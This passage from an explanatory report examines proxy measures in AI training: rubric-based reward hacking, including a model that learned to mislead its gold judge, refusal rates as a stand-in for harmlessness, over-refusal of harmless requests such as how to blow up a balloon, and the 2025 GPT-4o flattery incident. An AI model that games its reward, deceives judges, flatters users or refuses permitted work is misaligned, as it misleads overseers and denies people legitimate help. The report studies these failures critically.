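The average covers all the answers and corrects for their length. If the model typically gives each next word a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap is log(0.4/0.5), about −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.48, the gap shrinks to −0.04. A gap near zero means the model writes much the same answer with or without the rubric.

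The measure works because the model can already meet most of the rubric's criteria when told to. In medicine, the checkers gave the untrained model 0.75 when it could see the rubric, about twice the highest score it reached without the rubric after any amount of training with the weak judge. Training has to teach the model to write such answers without being told to.

In all four runs the gap rose and fell with the checkers' reward (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. A developer could therefore stop training when the gap peaks. In the medical runs with the weak judge, at three model sizes, this rule left the checkers' reward at most 0.13 percentage points below its peak. Stopping when the training reward was highest left it 0.45 to 1.81 points below. The benefit was modest because the checkers' reward fell only modestly after its peak.

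The gap measures only whether the model has stopped moving towards answers that fit the rubric. If the rubric gives bad answers higher scores than good ones, the gap will close as the answers get worse.

### When better judging is not enough

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the trained and untrained models on 500 medical questions to look for faults in the rubrics. They used the run with the strong judge, where errors in applying the rubric were fewest. Three judge models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric. Without it, they preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%.

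The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several dimensions:

| Dimension | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
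| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The trained model covers more ground, at nearly three times the length. Its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to about 5,800.

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from the balance of criteria in the rubrics. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria by what the judge has to check. Criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria about avoiding something, such as a false statement, carried 8.6%. A rubric-writer can list what a good answer contains much more easily than all the ways an answer can mislead or ramble. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

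This explanation rests on correlations. Among answers to the same question, those that earned more credit for inclusion tended to be longer and to contain more false claims. The proportion of claims that were false hardly changed with that credit, so the longer answers seem to contain more false claims because they make more claims overall. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that showing the rubrics caused this would require changing the rubrics' balance and training again.

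The closest experiment to such a test gives the explanation little support. Gunjal and colleagues removed every criterion about pitfalls from their rubrics and trained again, and the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They think the pitfall criteria, which a language model had written, may have been too vague to matter. HealthBench may also be poor at detecting any loss from removing them, because inclusion criteria carry 76.1% of its weight.

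Judges without a rubric are proxies too, which is a larger problem. Their instructions listed the dimensions in the table and told them to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That preference is sensible for medical advice, but it amounts to a second, general rubric and favours the untrained model's style. Some of the 78.4% comes from these instructions.

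On HealthBench questions the two kinds of judge disagree much less. When Mahmoud and colleagues excluded ties, the judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model on 407 of 718 questions (57%), although the trained model had gained about ten points out of 100 on the physicians' rubrics. Nobody asked patients or doctors which answers they preferred. Training clearly made the answers longer, more complete and somewhat less accurate, but it is less certain whether they became worse overall.

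### Two results and two threats

In Messick's terms, the errors in judging are mostly construct-irrelevant variance, and the rubrics' neglect of accuracy and brevity is mostly construct underrepresentation, but neither match is exact. An answer that gives half of what a criterion requires is usually better than one that gives none of it, and a reader may understand a warning that is only implied. Some of the credit that the checkers reject is therefore relevant to quality, even though it breaks the rubric's rules. The rubrics' gaps also create irrelevant variance, because a rubric that ignores length rewards padding. In the fence example, the missing reward for help with the quarrel and the misplaced reward for warnings were separate flaws, whereas here one long list of things to include produces both kinds.

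Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests why brevity in particular suffered: it competes almost by definition with completeness, which the rubrics reward.

The two problems also affect each other. In both subjects, overall quality, as judged without a rubric, fell less than half as much with the strong judge as with the weak one. In science, it fell only 0.31 points on the seven-point scale with the strong judge. A developer who sees quality fall therefore can't assume the rubric is to blame without checking the judging. *RubricArmor* (2026) criticizes studies of this kind for diagnosing reward hacking without repairing the faulty rubrics.

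### Planting the bias on purpose

In an ordinary training run, a judge has many biases at once and nobody knows when the model starts to exploit each of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got round this by adding a bias of their own. Their setup, called CHERRL, uses one judge to score a reply with the rubric and another to look for a single irrelevant feature:

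$$\text{training reward} = \text{rubric score} + 0.5 \times b$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the reply has the feature and 0 if not. The rubric score without the bonus is the reference measure. It also comes from a language model, but two of the researchers graded a sample by hand, and their scores differed from the model's by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The researchers tested four features that earned a bonus: particular words or phrases, a warm closing tone, the model's praise of its own reply, and a rigid format such as exactly three labelled parts. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, with each feature on two sets of tasks, one about following instructions and one using HealthBench. In six of these eight settings, the model learned to collect the bonus while its rubric score stalled or fell.

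No hacking appeared in the other two cases, a warm tone in instruction-following and a rigid format in health advice. Wang and colleagues think the model wrote replies with these features too rarely for the bonus to reinforce them, and that longer training might have changed this.

They date the onset of hacking to the first step at which the bonus adds noticeably to the average reward and the feature is common among the highest-scoring replies. Because "noticeably" and "common" can be defined in different ways, they tried twelve combinations of thresholds and used the step that came up most often. The choice of thresholds mattered most for the rigid format, where the onset ranged from step 301 to step 443.

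| Tasks | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio early in training | Onset (step) | Benchmark score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Instructions | Rigid format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |
| Health | Particular phrases | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Warm tone | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |

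The first three rows use IFBench, a separate test of instruction-following. The untrained model scored 31.7 on it, and a model trained without any planted bias scored 33.3. All three hacked models scored below the untrained one. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8 and the bias-free one 47.4. The self-praising model did badly there, but the other two hacked models still beat the untrained model, so for them hacking removed only part of the improvement from training.

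Results on general tests were less consistent. On WritingBench, a test of writing, every hacked model scored below the untrained one, but so did the models trained without a planted bias. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, the self-praising model from the instruction tasks scored 10.5, slightly above the untrained model's 10.3 and well above the bias-free model's 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge also gives higher scores for some of the same habits, which would make the benchmark a poor way to detect them.

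Wang and colleagues also built an agent to find when the hacking began from the training logs, without the separate rubric score. The best version compared early and late replies, guessed at a shortcut, and narrowed down when it had spread. Its estimates were off by 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor that looked at samples from each step in isolation missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

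### Shortcuts that travel with success

The column of odds ratios is the most interesting for a theory of indicators. Wang and colleagues counted how often each feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful replies during the first 60 steps, before any hacking had begun. If a feature appears in 20% of successes and 10% of failures, its odds are 0.25 and 0.11, which gives an odds ratio of 2.25. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in successes than in failures, and a ratio below 1 means the reverse.

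Within each set of tasks, the model exploited the bias sooner when the odds ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training algorithm at first mostly reinforces good replies, so a feature that often appears in them spreads too and is already common when the bonus starts to make a difference. When a feature appears mostly in poor replies, its association with them slows its spread.

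The helpline number in the hypothetical harmlessness rubric correlates with success because careful replies tended to include it. If the finding is general, this correlation would help the model learn the shortcut early in training. Developers choose indicators because they correlate with the desired quality, so the most reasonable choices could be among the quickest to stop measuring it.

The evidence for this is thin, however. Each set of tasks has only three runs, and if the order were random, both sets would still fit the pattern perfectly one time in 36. Self-praise also comes last in both sets, so something peculiar to it could explain much of the pattern. One possibility is its rarity, since a model can be slow to exploit a habit it seldom shows, regardless of what the habit is correlated with. None of the features was strongly associated with success either. The highest odds ratio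 was 1.09, far below what one would expect of a well-chosen indicator.

Wang and colleagues repeated two of the runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 and concluded that the pattern held. Their figures don't support this conclusion across the two sets of tasks. With a bonus of 1.0, the phrases in health advice had an odds ratio of 0.87 and the rigid format in instruction-following had one of 0.95, yet the model exploited the phrases at step 70 and the format only at step 262. The same reversal appears with a bonus of 0.3. These runs can't test the pattern within a set of tasks, because they include only one feature from each. The idea is worth testing with features that are positively correlated with success.

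The size of the bonus had a clearer effect on when hacking began. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 made hacking start at step 70 instead of step 133 for the phrases, and at step 262 instead of step 316 for the format. This fits Campbell's claim that more pressure on an indicator does more damage, or at least does it sooner.

Once hacking had started, how fast a feature spread depended on how easily the model could produce it. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the rigid format in only 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other features. This format also spread slowly, and a larger bonus didn't speed it up.

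### How far a model judge can stand in for the truth

All of these experiments use language models to judge quality, and training can also produce outputs that those models misjudge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how well a judge's accuracy before training predicts its usefulness in training other models. They treated GPT-OSS-120B as the "gold" judge, taught smaller judges to imitate it, and trained other models with the smaller judges' scores.

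All the models trained with small judges that gave a score straight away ended up with nearly full marks from those judges, while their scores from the gold judge fell. Larger judges only delayed this. Giving a 14-billion-parameter judge a rubric for each question raised its agreement with the gold judge from 87.8 to 89.7 out of 100, but models trained with it still learned to exploit it. Liu and colleagues' judges gave one score for the whole answer even when they had a rubric, so these experiments don't directly test rewards that add up separate criteria.

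Other judges reasoned in writing before giving a score. One of these, with only 4 billion parameters, agreed with the gold judge slightly less often, at 85.9. Yet models trained with it also scored very well with the gold judge. When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that at least one model had learned to mislead the gold judge instead of helping the user. Similar replies also misled GPT-4.1, the judge on a public benchmark, where the trained model, though small, outranked several much stronger ones.

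The gold judge in that study is the same model as the strong judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, where its error rate stayed flat. Misleading answers rose sharply only after 700 to 1,000 training steps, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues trained for about 475. The settings differed in many other ways, so the step counts aren't directly comparable. Still, the flat error rate in the shorter experiments is weak evidence that it would have stayed flat with more training.

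Using three checkers from different companies is better than relying on a single stronger judge, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does for a similar comparison. It makes a shared blind spot less likely but doesn't rule one out. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each main setting only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

### From answer quality to values

None of these studies trained a model to be harmless. Their findings are relevant to training on values mainly because they show how failures happen. A judge that gives credit for meeting only half of a compound criterion about plasma volume will probably do the same with "declines to give the steps and explains why". A rubric about values can also reward easy additions, such as an expression of concern, more readily than it penalises the many ways of doing harm.

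The percentages don't carry over to rubrics for values. A rubric for refusals may put most of its weight on what a response should avoid, and the best refusal may be two sentences long, so training on it might produce too many refusals rather than long answers. Errors may also be harder to detect. Experts can look up whether plasma volume rises in pregnancy, but they may disagree in good faith about whether a reply to an angry man was harmful.

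One result from the medical runs concerns something close to a value. With the strong judge, the share of criteria met rose most for those that called for a safety disclaimer, such as advice to consult a doctor, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Judges without the rubric, whose instructions for rating safety specifically mentioned appropriate caveats, lowered their safety rating slightly, from 5.76 to 5.61. New factual errors may have cancelled out some benefit from the disclaimers. But a developer who used disclaimers as an indicator of safety would have seen the count more than double in a model whose answers were, if anything, a little less safe.

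## Refusal as a measure of harmlessness

Refusals have counted for much more than disclaimers as a sign of safety. Safety benchmarks commonly report how often a model refuses, and developers have long trained models to refuse harmful requests. Some recent studies score the same replies for both refusal and harm, which allows a fairly direct comparison between refusal and part of the harmlessness it is supposed to indicate.

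### Why developers counted refusals

Early assistants generally responded to a request for help with an assault by either giving the steps or apologising and stopping, so the number of apologies was close to the number of harmful answers avoided. If a test included only requests that any assistant should decline, a refusal was also the correct reply.

Under OpenAI's older rules, a model was supposed to refuse outright any request for advice or instructions for wrongdoing, according to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025). Yuan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, want to replace this approach, but they still call it appropriate for early models that did not reason before answering, such as GPT-4 (2023).

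Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Constitutional AI* (2022) that crowdworkers who rated replies for training had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. The resulting assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could keep evading for the rest of the conversation. The crowdworkers had some reason for this, since an evasive reply does no direct harm, but for the new study Bai and colleagues told them to prefer a thoughtful harmless reply to an evasive one.

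By 2024 researchers had built tests for over-refusal, including two described in *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero et al., 2026). XSTest, by Paul Röttger and colleagues, contains 250 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones in wording or topic, along with 200 unsafe prompts. OR-Bench, by Justin Cui and colleagues, uses automatically generated prompts that seem toxic but are harmless. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), Kim and Kim give an example of over-refusal. When they asked one model how to blow up a balloon, it apologised and said it couldn't provide information that might cause harm.

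### A hundred requests

Suppose a developer tests a model on 40 harmful and 60 harmless requests, trains it to refuse more, and tests it again. The numbers here are invented:

| | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (of 40) | 30 | 38 | +8 |
| Harmless requests refused (of 60) | 3 | 27 | +24 |
| All refusals | 33 | 65 | +32 |
| Requests handled correctly | 87 | 71 | −16 |

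After training, the number of refusals nearly doubles, from 33 to 65. Of the 32 extra refusals, 8 prevent harm and 24 deny someone legitimate help. The share of refusals that are correct falls from 91% (30 of 33) to 58% (38 of 65), so a refusal is weaker evidence that the model has recognised something dangerous.

The developer might still think the change worthwhile. If one harmful answer is more than three times as bad as one wrongly refused question, preventing 8 harmful answers outweighs wrongly refusing 24 questions. But the balance depends on how many of the requests are harmful. If only 10 in 1,000 were, the same refusal rates would produce 2 extra refusals of harmful requests and 396 of harmless ones. The change would then be worthwhile only if a harmful answer were more than 198 times as bad as a wrongly refused question.

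A developer who tested the model on only the 40 harmful requests would see the refusal rate rise from 75% to 95% and have no reason to worry. Like the invented assault rubric, such a test underrepresents harmlessness.

The example simplifies real replies by assuming that a refusal always prevents harm and that any other reply to a harmful request causes some harm.

### A partial measure from the start

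A model can refuse less often without doing more harm. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) gave four OpenAI models 50 harmful chemistry requests, three times each. They also repeated the requests with each model in five agent harnesses, programs that supply a model with instructions and tools. They detected refusals by searching for key phrases and used GPT-5.5 to judge whether answers were harmful. The models' parameters did not change, so training cannot explain the differences between harnesses.

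These are the percentages of replies that refused and that were harmful, for two of the models, when the researchers made the requests directly and without any trick:

| Set-up | GPT-5.2: refused | GPT-5.2: harmful | GPT-6-Luna: refused | GPT-6-Luna: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 98.7 | 1.3 | 46.0 | 2.7 |
| STELLA | 95.3 | 0.7 | 43.3 | 2.0 |
| ChemToolAgent | 84.0 | 15.3 | 64.7 | 2.7 |
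| CACTUS | 82.0 | 1.3 | 58.0 | 2.0 |
| Biomni | 78.0 | 16.0 | 57.3 | 2.0 |
| DrugAgent | 18.7 | 50.0 | 8.7 | 1.3 |

In the DrugAgent harness, GPT-6-Luna's refusals fell from 46.0% to 8.7%, but its harmful answers stayed rare. They went from four in 150 replies (2.7%) to two in 150 (1.3%), a drop too small to count as an improvement. A developer who looked only at refusals would have concluded that the harness had removed most of the model's caution.

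That conclusion would have been right for GPT-5.2, whose refusals in the same harness fell from 98.7% to 18.7% while its harmful answers rose from 1.3% to 50.0%. Similar refusal rates didn't always mean similar harm either. GPT-5.2 refused about as often in CACTUS as in ChemToolAgent but gave harmful answers more than ten times as often in ChemToolAgent.

In DrugAgent, about nine in ten of GPT-6-Luna's replies were apparently neither refusals nor harmful answers. The published rates don't show what these replies contained. Lee and colleagues point out that a reply can receive neither label because it is incomplete or technically wrong, and they warn against relying on such errors for safety as models improve. The model may also have declined in words that the phrase search missed.

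Incompetence can look like safety in other settings too. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports an automated audit of 200 answers in Chinese and Hindi that had counted as non-harmful. The audit classed 40.0% of them as genuine refusals. Another 51.5% either declined because of the language involved or failed to produce a usable answer, and the remaining 8.5% looked at least partly harmful. The average harm rate was 52.7% across four languages with less training data than English, compared with 64.3% in English, but the models did not refuse more often. They seem to have done less harm partly because they were worse at the task. A low harm score can therefore reflect inability, so comparing it with a refusal count cannot settle how harmless a model is.

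A model can also fail to answer a harmless request without refusing it. *EmoRSS* (Miao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) added emotional statements to ordinary requests. A user who says she is frightened and then asks a practical question may get only reassurance. Of 128 harmless emotional requests, Llama-3.1-8B left 30 unanswered and Qwen3-8B left 18. These totals include both refusals and sympathetic replies that ignored the question.

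The separate refusal rates in the same study appear to correspond to about 25 refusals by Llama and 27 by Qwen. If so, at least five of Llama's failures to answer were not counted as refusals, and at least nine of the Qwen replies counted as refusals did answer the question. A developer who compared the two models on refusals alone would have thought them about equally unhelpful.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* that models sometimes announce a refusal and then do the task anyway, or agree to a task and then not do it. They therefore classify replies first by whether they deliver what the user asked for, and only then by their wording. Their category of implicit non-compliance would include quietly replacing a harmful request with a harmless one.

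Li and colleagues tested this classification on 16 models and 200 harmful prompts. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies by hand and agreed every time on whether the model had complied. GPT-5.5 matched the human labels on 95 of the 100. It then classified all 3,200 replies, labelling 17% as full compliance and 4% as partial. So checking whether replies comply is practical on a large scale, at least for plainly harmful requests.

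A model can treat people unfairly by refusing. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small models about everyday situations, such as renting a room to someone with a mental health condition, and varied the person's nationality. Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. The other two models refused none, so the result provides little evidence about how common the problem is.

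Researchers who audit models for bias often discard refusals before scoring the replies. Kashif and colleagues included them, but the scores still didn't reveal that Llama refused questions about one group more often. The judge models that could distinguish biased from unbiased replies rated most refusals as unbiased, so the group with more refusals appeared to face less bias. One word-matching tool seemed to detect the disparity, but only because its list of hateful words included "can", which it matched in "I can't". Even a perfect judge would miss the disparity if it scored one reply at a time, because detecting it requires comparing replies to the same question about different groups.

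### What refusal training changes

None of these comparisons involved training a model to refuse more, so they show what refusal counts miss but not how training affects the counts. López-Ávila and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B before and after such training. They gave the model about 40,000 requests for politically manipulative writing, instructed it to refuse, and then trained it to give the refusals without the instruction. Only replies that a classifier called WildGuard labeled as refusals could go into the training data.

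| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Refused requests for political manipulation | 9.5% | 84.8% |
| Gave unsafe replies on three general tests of harm | 26.3% | 0.1% |
| Refused safe prompts in XSTest | 2.0% | 74.0% |

The training data were entirely political, but the model became much safer on non-political harmful requests. The model, which López-Ávila and colleagues call a blunt refusal machine, also refused roughly three in four of XSTest's safe prompts.

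Refusals also became less informative. Before training, the model was nearly five times as likely to refuse a manipulative request as a safe XSTest prompt. Afterwards, it was only about 1.15 times as likely. These ratios are rough because the two sets of prompts cover different subjects, but the fall is large. This is the most direct evidence here that training on refusals can make refusal a worse indicator, as well as damage the behaviour it is meant to indicate.

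However, refusing more harmful requests still went with giving fewer unsafe replies. López-Ávila and colleagues also measured both rates on the same harmful requests at successive points in training. In 22 runs whose training data included general or dangerous-sounding harmless requests, the average correlations between the two rates were about −0.99.

In five runs that trained on refusals alone, the average correlation was only −0.29, probably because both rates barely varied within a run (by less than one percentage point). One of these runs produced the model that refused 74% of XSTest's safe prompts. A developer who compared that model's refusals of harmful requests with its harm score would have found nothing wrong, because neither measure included harmless requests.

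Over-refusal depended heavily on the other training data. López-Ávila and colleagues wrote pairs of requests on the same subject, a manipulative one to refuse and a harmless one to answer. In a pair about an Australian refugee policy, the harmless request asks what part the country's border force played in carrying it out, and the manipulative one asks for a condemnation of the force. In one comparison, a model trained without the harmless halves refused 91.9% of the manipulative requests and 32.9% of the harmless ones in a separate set of pairs. When the training data included about 5,000 harmless halves, the refusal rates were 87.7% and 4.2%.

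The extra data made refusals far more informative but slightly reduced safety. López-Ávila and colleagues also cite an earlier method, ThinkSafe, which trained the same model to refuse a broader range of harmful requests, with a reported over-refusal rate of only 1.2% on XSTest. Training a model to refuse can therefore make refusal a worse indicator of harmlessness, but doesn't necessarily do so.

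### The stock apology

Kim and Kim trace some of the over-refusal to the wording of the training replies. They took 256 requests from a safety dataset, along with the refusals that went with them, and divided each refusal into a stock apology ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and the reasons that followed. They then trained small models on the apologies, the reasons or both, and mixed in 1,024 ordinary instructions and answers. The table shows the percentage of requests that two of the models went on to answer:

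| Model and training replies | Harmless: XSTest | Harmless: OKTest | Harmful: AdvBench | Harmful: MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, apology and reasons | 39 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, apology only | 48 | 44 | 3 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasons only | 71 | 60 | 2 | 6 |
| Mistral-7B, apology and reasons | 49 | 55 | 1 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B, apology only | 56 | 53 | 5 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B, reasons only | 75 | 77 | 4 | 6 |

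Like the question about the balloon, the harmless requests all resemble harmful ones. Both models answered many more of them after training on reasons alone. But they also answered slightly more of the harmful requests in MaliciousInstruct. On four harder sets of prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training, the reasons-only models did about as well as those trained on apologies and reasons together.

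Kim and Kim think that stock apologies teach models to react to superficial features of a request. Because the apology is much the same in every example, a model can learn to produce it whenever a request contains a phrase such as "blow up". A reason has to fit the request, and it is hard to give one for refusing to explain how to blow up a balloon. Two further results support this explanation. When the reasons named the specific act instead of referring to "such a request", Llama answered 80% of the harmless XSTest prompts, up from 66%. When the apology came at the end of the reply instead of the beginning, Llama answered 60% of them, up from 39%.

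The reasons-only model still refused when Kim and Kim asked how to blow up a house. It said this was illegal and dangerous, and advised the user to seek professional help with any problem at home. The reply contained no apology and no "I can't", so a search for those phrases would not count it as a refusal. Training on reasons made the models better at distinguishing harmful from harmless requests, but a developer who counted stock phrases would probably see only a drop in refusals.

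### Rewarding safe help

OpenAI has moved away from rewarding refusals as such. Yuan and colleagues compare two requests for the same hazardous technical details, one worded neutrally and the other more suspiciously. The company's o3 model, which had learned to refuse, answered the neutral request in full and refused the suspicious one outright. The refusal gave little protection, because a user could get the same information by rephrasing the request.

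Their alternative, safe-completion training, judges the reply instead of the request. First, the model studies examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a general answer without dangerous details, and a refusal that offers alternatives. It then goes through reinforcement learning with the reward

$$r = h \times s$$

Here $s$ measures safety, from 0 for a severe violation of OpenAI's policy to 1 for full compliance. Helpfulness, $h$, also runs from 0 to 1. A reply can count as helpful by doing what the user asked or by offering a clear explanation and useful alternatives.

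Suppose a full answer to a harmful request has $h=1$ and $s=0$, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might have $h=0.1$ and $s=1$, for a reward of 0.1. A refusal that explains the danger and suggests something safer might have $h=0.6$ and $s=1$, for a reward of 0.6. In the invented assault rubric, courtesy partly made up for dangerous instructions. Multiplying $h$ and $s$ prevents that, and it also rewards the model for doing more than apologising.

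To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models in the style of OpenAI's o4-mini that were meant to differ only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which had received safe-completion training. Outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, then judged pairs of replies to 2,000 ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour, with three to five reviewers per pair.

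| Model | Share of replies judged safe | Share of pairs in which judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Matched model, refusal training | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Matched model, safe-completion training | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o3 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.90 | 0.56 |

The remaining pairs were ties. The matched models were about equally safe, but reviewers much more often found the safe-completion model more helpful. They also gave the lowest safety rating to a third fewer of its replies than of the other matched model's. GPT-5 received that rating on half as many replies as o3. The comparison between o3 and GPT-5 is more realistic but harder to interpret, because those models also differ in design, training data and general ability.

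A judge model also graded replies to about 9,000 prompts. It rated GPT-5 safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and by 10 points on malicious ones. It graded the severity of unsafe replies too, which a refusal count does not measure. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's.

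These results call for caution, partly because the study is a company's evaluation of its own method on its own users' prompts. The judge model scored helpfulness from 1 to 4 and gave hard refusals the lowest score. The safe-completion model gained more than a full point on malicious requests, but much of that gain may come from how the scale scores refusals. The human reviewers compared replies directly, without this scale, so their judgments are more informative. Even so, reviewers would probably rate almost any other safe reply as more helpful than a bare refusal.

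OpenAI had also relaxed its rules on wrongdoing to allow general information that it had previously told models to withhold. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the new rules rather than the new reward. In the matched comparison, safety scores from the judge model declined slightly on malicious requests about illicit activity. Yuan and colleagues think these additional failures were probably of low severity.

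If the human ratings are right, a model can replace many flat refusals with safe help without becoming less safe, which is evidence that refusal was an incomplete measure of harmlessness. It is weaker evidence that training had made refusal a worse measure, because both matched models had received safety training and neither comparison followed a single model over time. The example with two wordings is more direct evidence of that, since it suggests that o3 had learned to associate refusal with how a request sounds. But we can't tell from one example how often this happened, or whether o3 would have been less sensitive to wording without refusal training.

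### Where the count still works

Some requests should always get a refusal. Under OpenAI's revised policy, models should refuse politely when a user states a clear intention to cause harm, even if the information is general enough to share with someone else. For such requests, counting refusals directly measures the behaviour the developer wants. The small decline in the OpenAI study came from malicious requests, so a developer who adopts safe-completion training has good reason to keep counting refusals of those requests.

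Counting refusals also takes little effort, and almost anyone can check the count. A reader can see whether a model declined without knowing any chemistry, whereas Lee and colleagues say that judging whether a chemistry answer would really work requires an expert. But automatic counts need some care. Kashif and colleagues ran a second set of prompts that asked what action to take in situations such as allocating housing. Their original search missed 20 of Llama's refusals of prompts about North Koreans because those replies used a curly apostrophe in "can't". As a result, Llama appeared to refuse prompts about North Koreans 1.15 times as often as prompts about Americans, while the corrected figure was 1.76.

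A sudden fall in refusals is also a useful warning. GPT-5.2's refusal rate in DrugAgent fell from 98.7% to 18.7%, which would have alerted a developer to a serious problem. For GPT-6-Luna, the same warning would have been a false alarm, but investigating it needlessly would have been a much smaller mistake than missing the harm from GPT-5.2.

A high refusal rate means little unless developers also count refusals of harmless requests, and one over-refusal test may not be enough. In another comparison, López-Ávila and colleagues expanded Qwen3-8B's training data with checked answers to harmless political questions. The model's refusal rate on the harmless prompts in the held-out political pairs fell from 53.0% to 4.6%. Its over-refusal rate on XSTest stayed at 13.2%, so a developer who used only XSTest would have missed the improvement.

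## What released and frontier models show

Without a test for a behavior, developers can miss damage as easily as improvement. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery. The case shows that a training reward can produce bad behavior in a product that 500 million people use each week. The cause is harder to identify because OpenAI changed several things at once and most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI itself.

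### An update that users liked

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on a combination of rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. These ratings were a reasonable indicator of usefulness, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users may also give a thumbs-up to a reply because it agrees with them. The update also changed how the model used its memory of users and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

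OpenAI reports that the combined update generally did well on its standard tests of behaviour before release, and that the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for flattery. OpenAI had to weigh these vague concerns against the good results, and it released the update.

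The rollout ended on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was also endorsing users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

The trial with users was a poor audit test because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had added to the reward. If training made replies more pleasing but no more useful, those ratings would rise in the trial too. The testers' impressions were closer to an audit, since nobody had trained the model to improve them, but they were too vague to identify the fault.

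OpenAI gave two slightly different explanations for GPT‑4o's flattery. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes it to relying too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, OpenAI's "early assessment" was that several changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Adding a new reward can weaken the existing ones even if they are unchanged, because they then make up a smaller share of the total. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally. Neither post reports a training run that left out only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the ratings are the main suspected cause but not a proven one.

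Later research makes user ratings a more plausible cause of flattery. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* describes a Stanford study, published in *Science* in March 2026, that tested 11 models on personal dilemmas. The models sided with the user 49% more often than people did. The study's 2,400 participants preferred the flattering answers and became more convinced that they were right. A reward based on such preferences would favour flattery even if every user rated replies honestly.

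The effects on users are harder to establish. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report from October 2026 that linked long chatbot conversations to at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting. Many of the reported cases involved GPT-4o, but some involved other models, and the link doesn't prove that a chatbot caused any of the deaths. The cases also concern GPT-4o in general, not specifically the April update, which lasted only a few days. On Messick's test, these harms would count against the thumbs ratings as a measure only if someone traced them to the flattery that the ratings had rewarded.

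### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company eventually traced the cause of a much less serious problem more thoroughly. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. When OpenAI investigated, a safety researcher who had noticed odd creature metaphors asked colleagues to look into those too, and they found that the word "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's replies.

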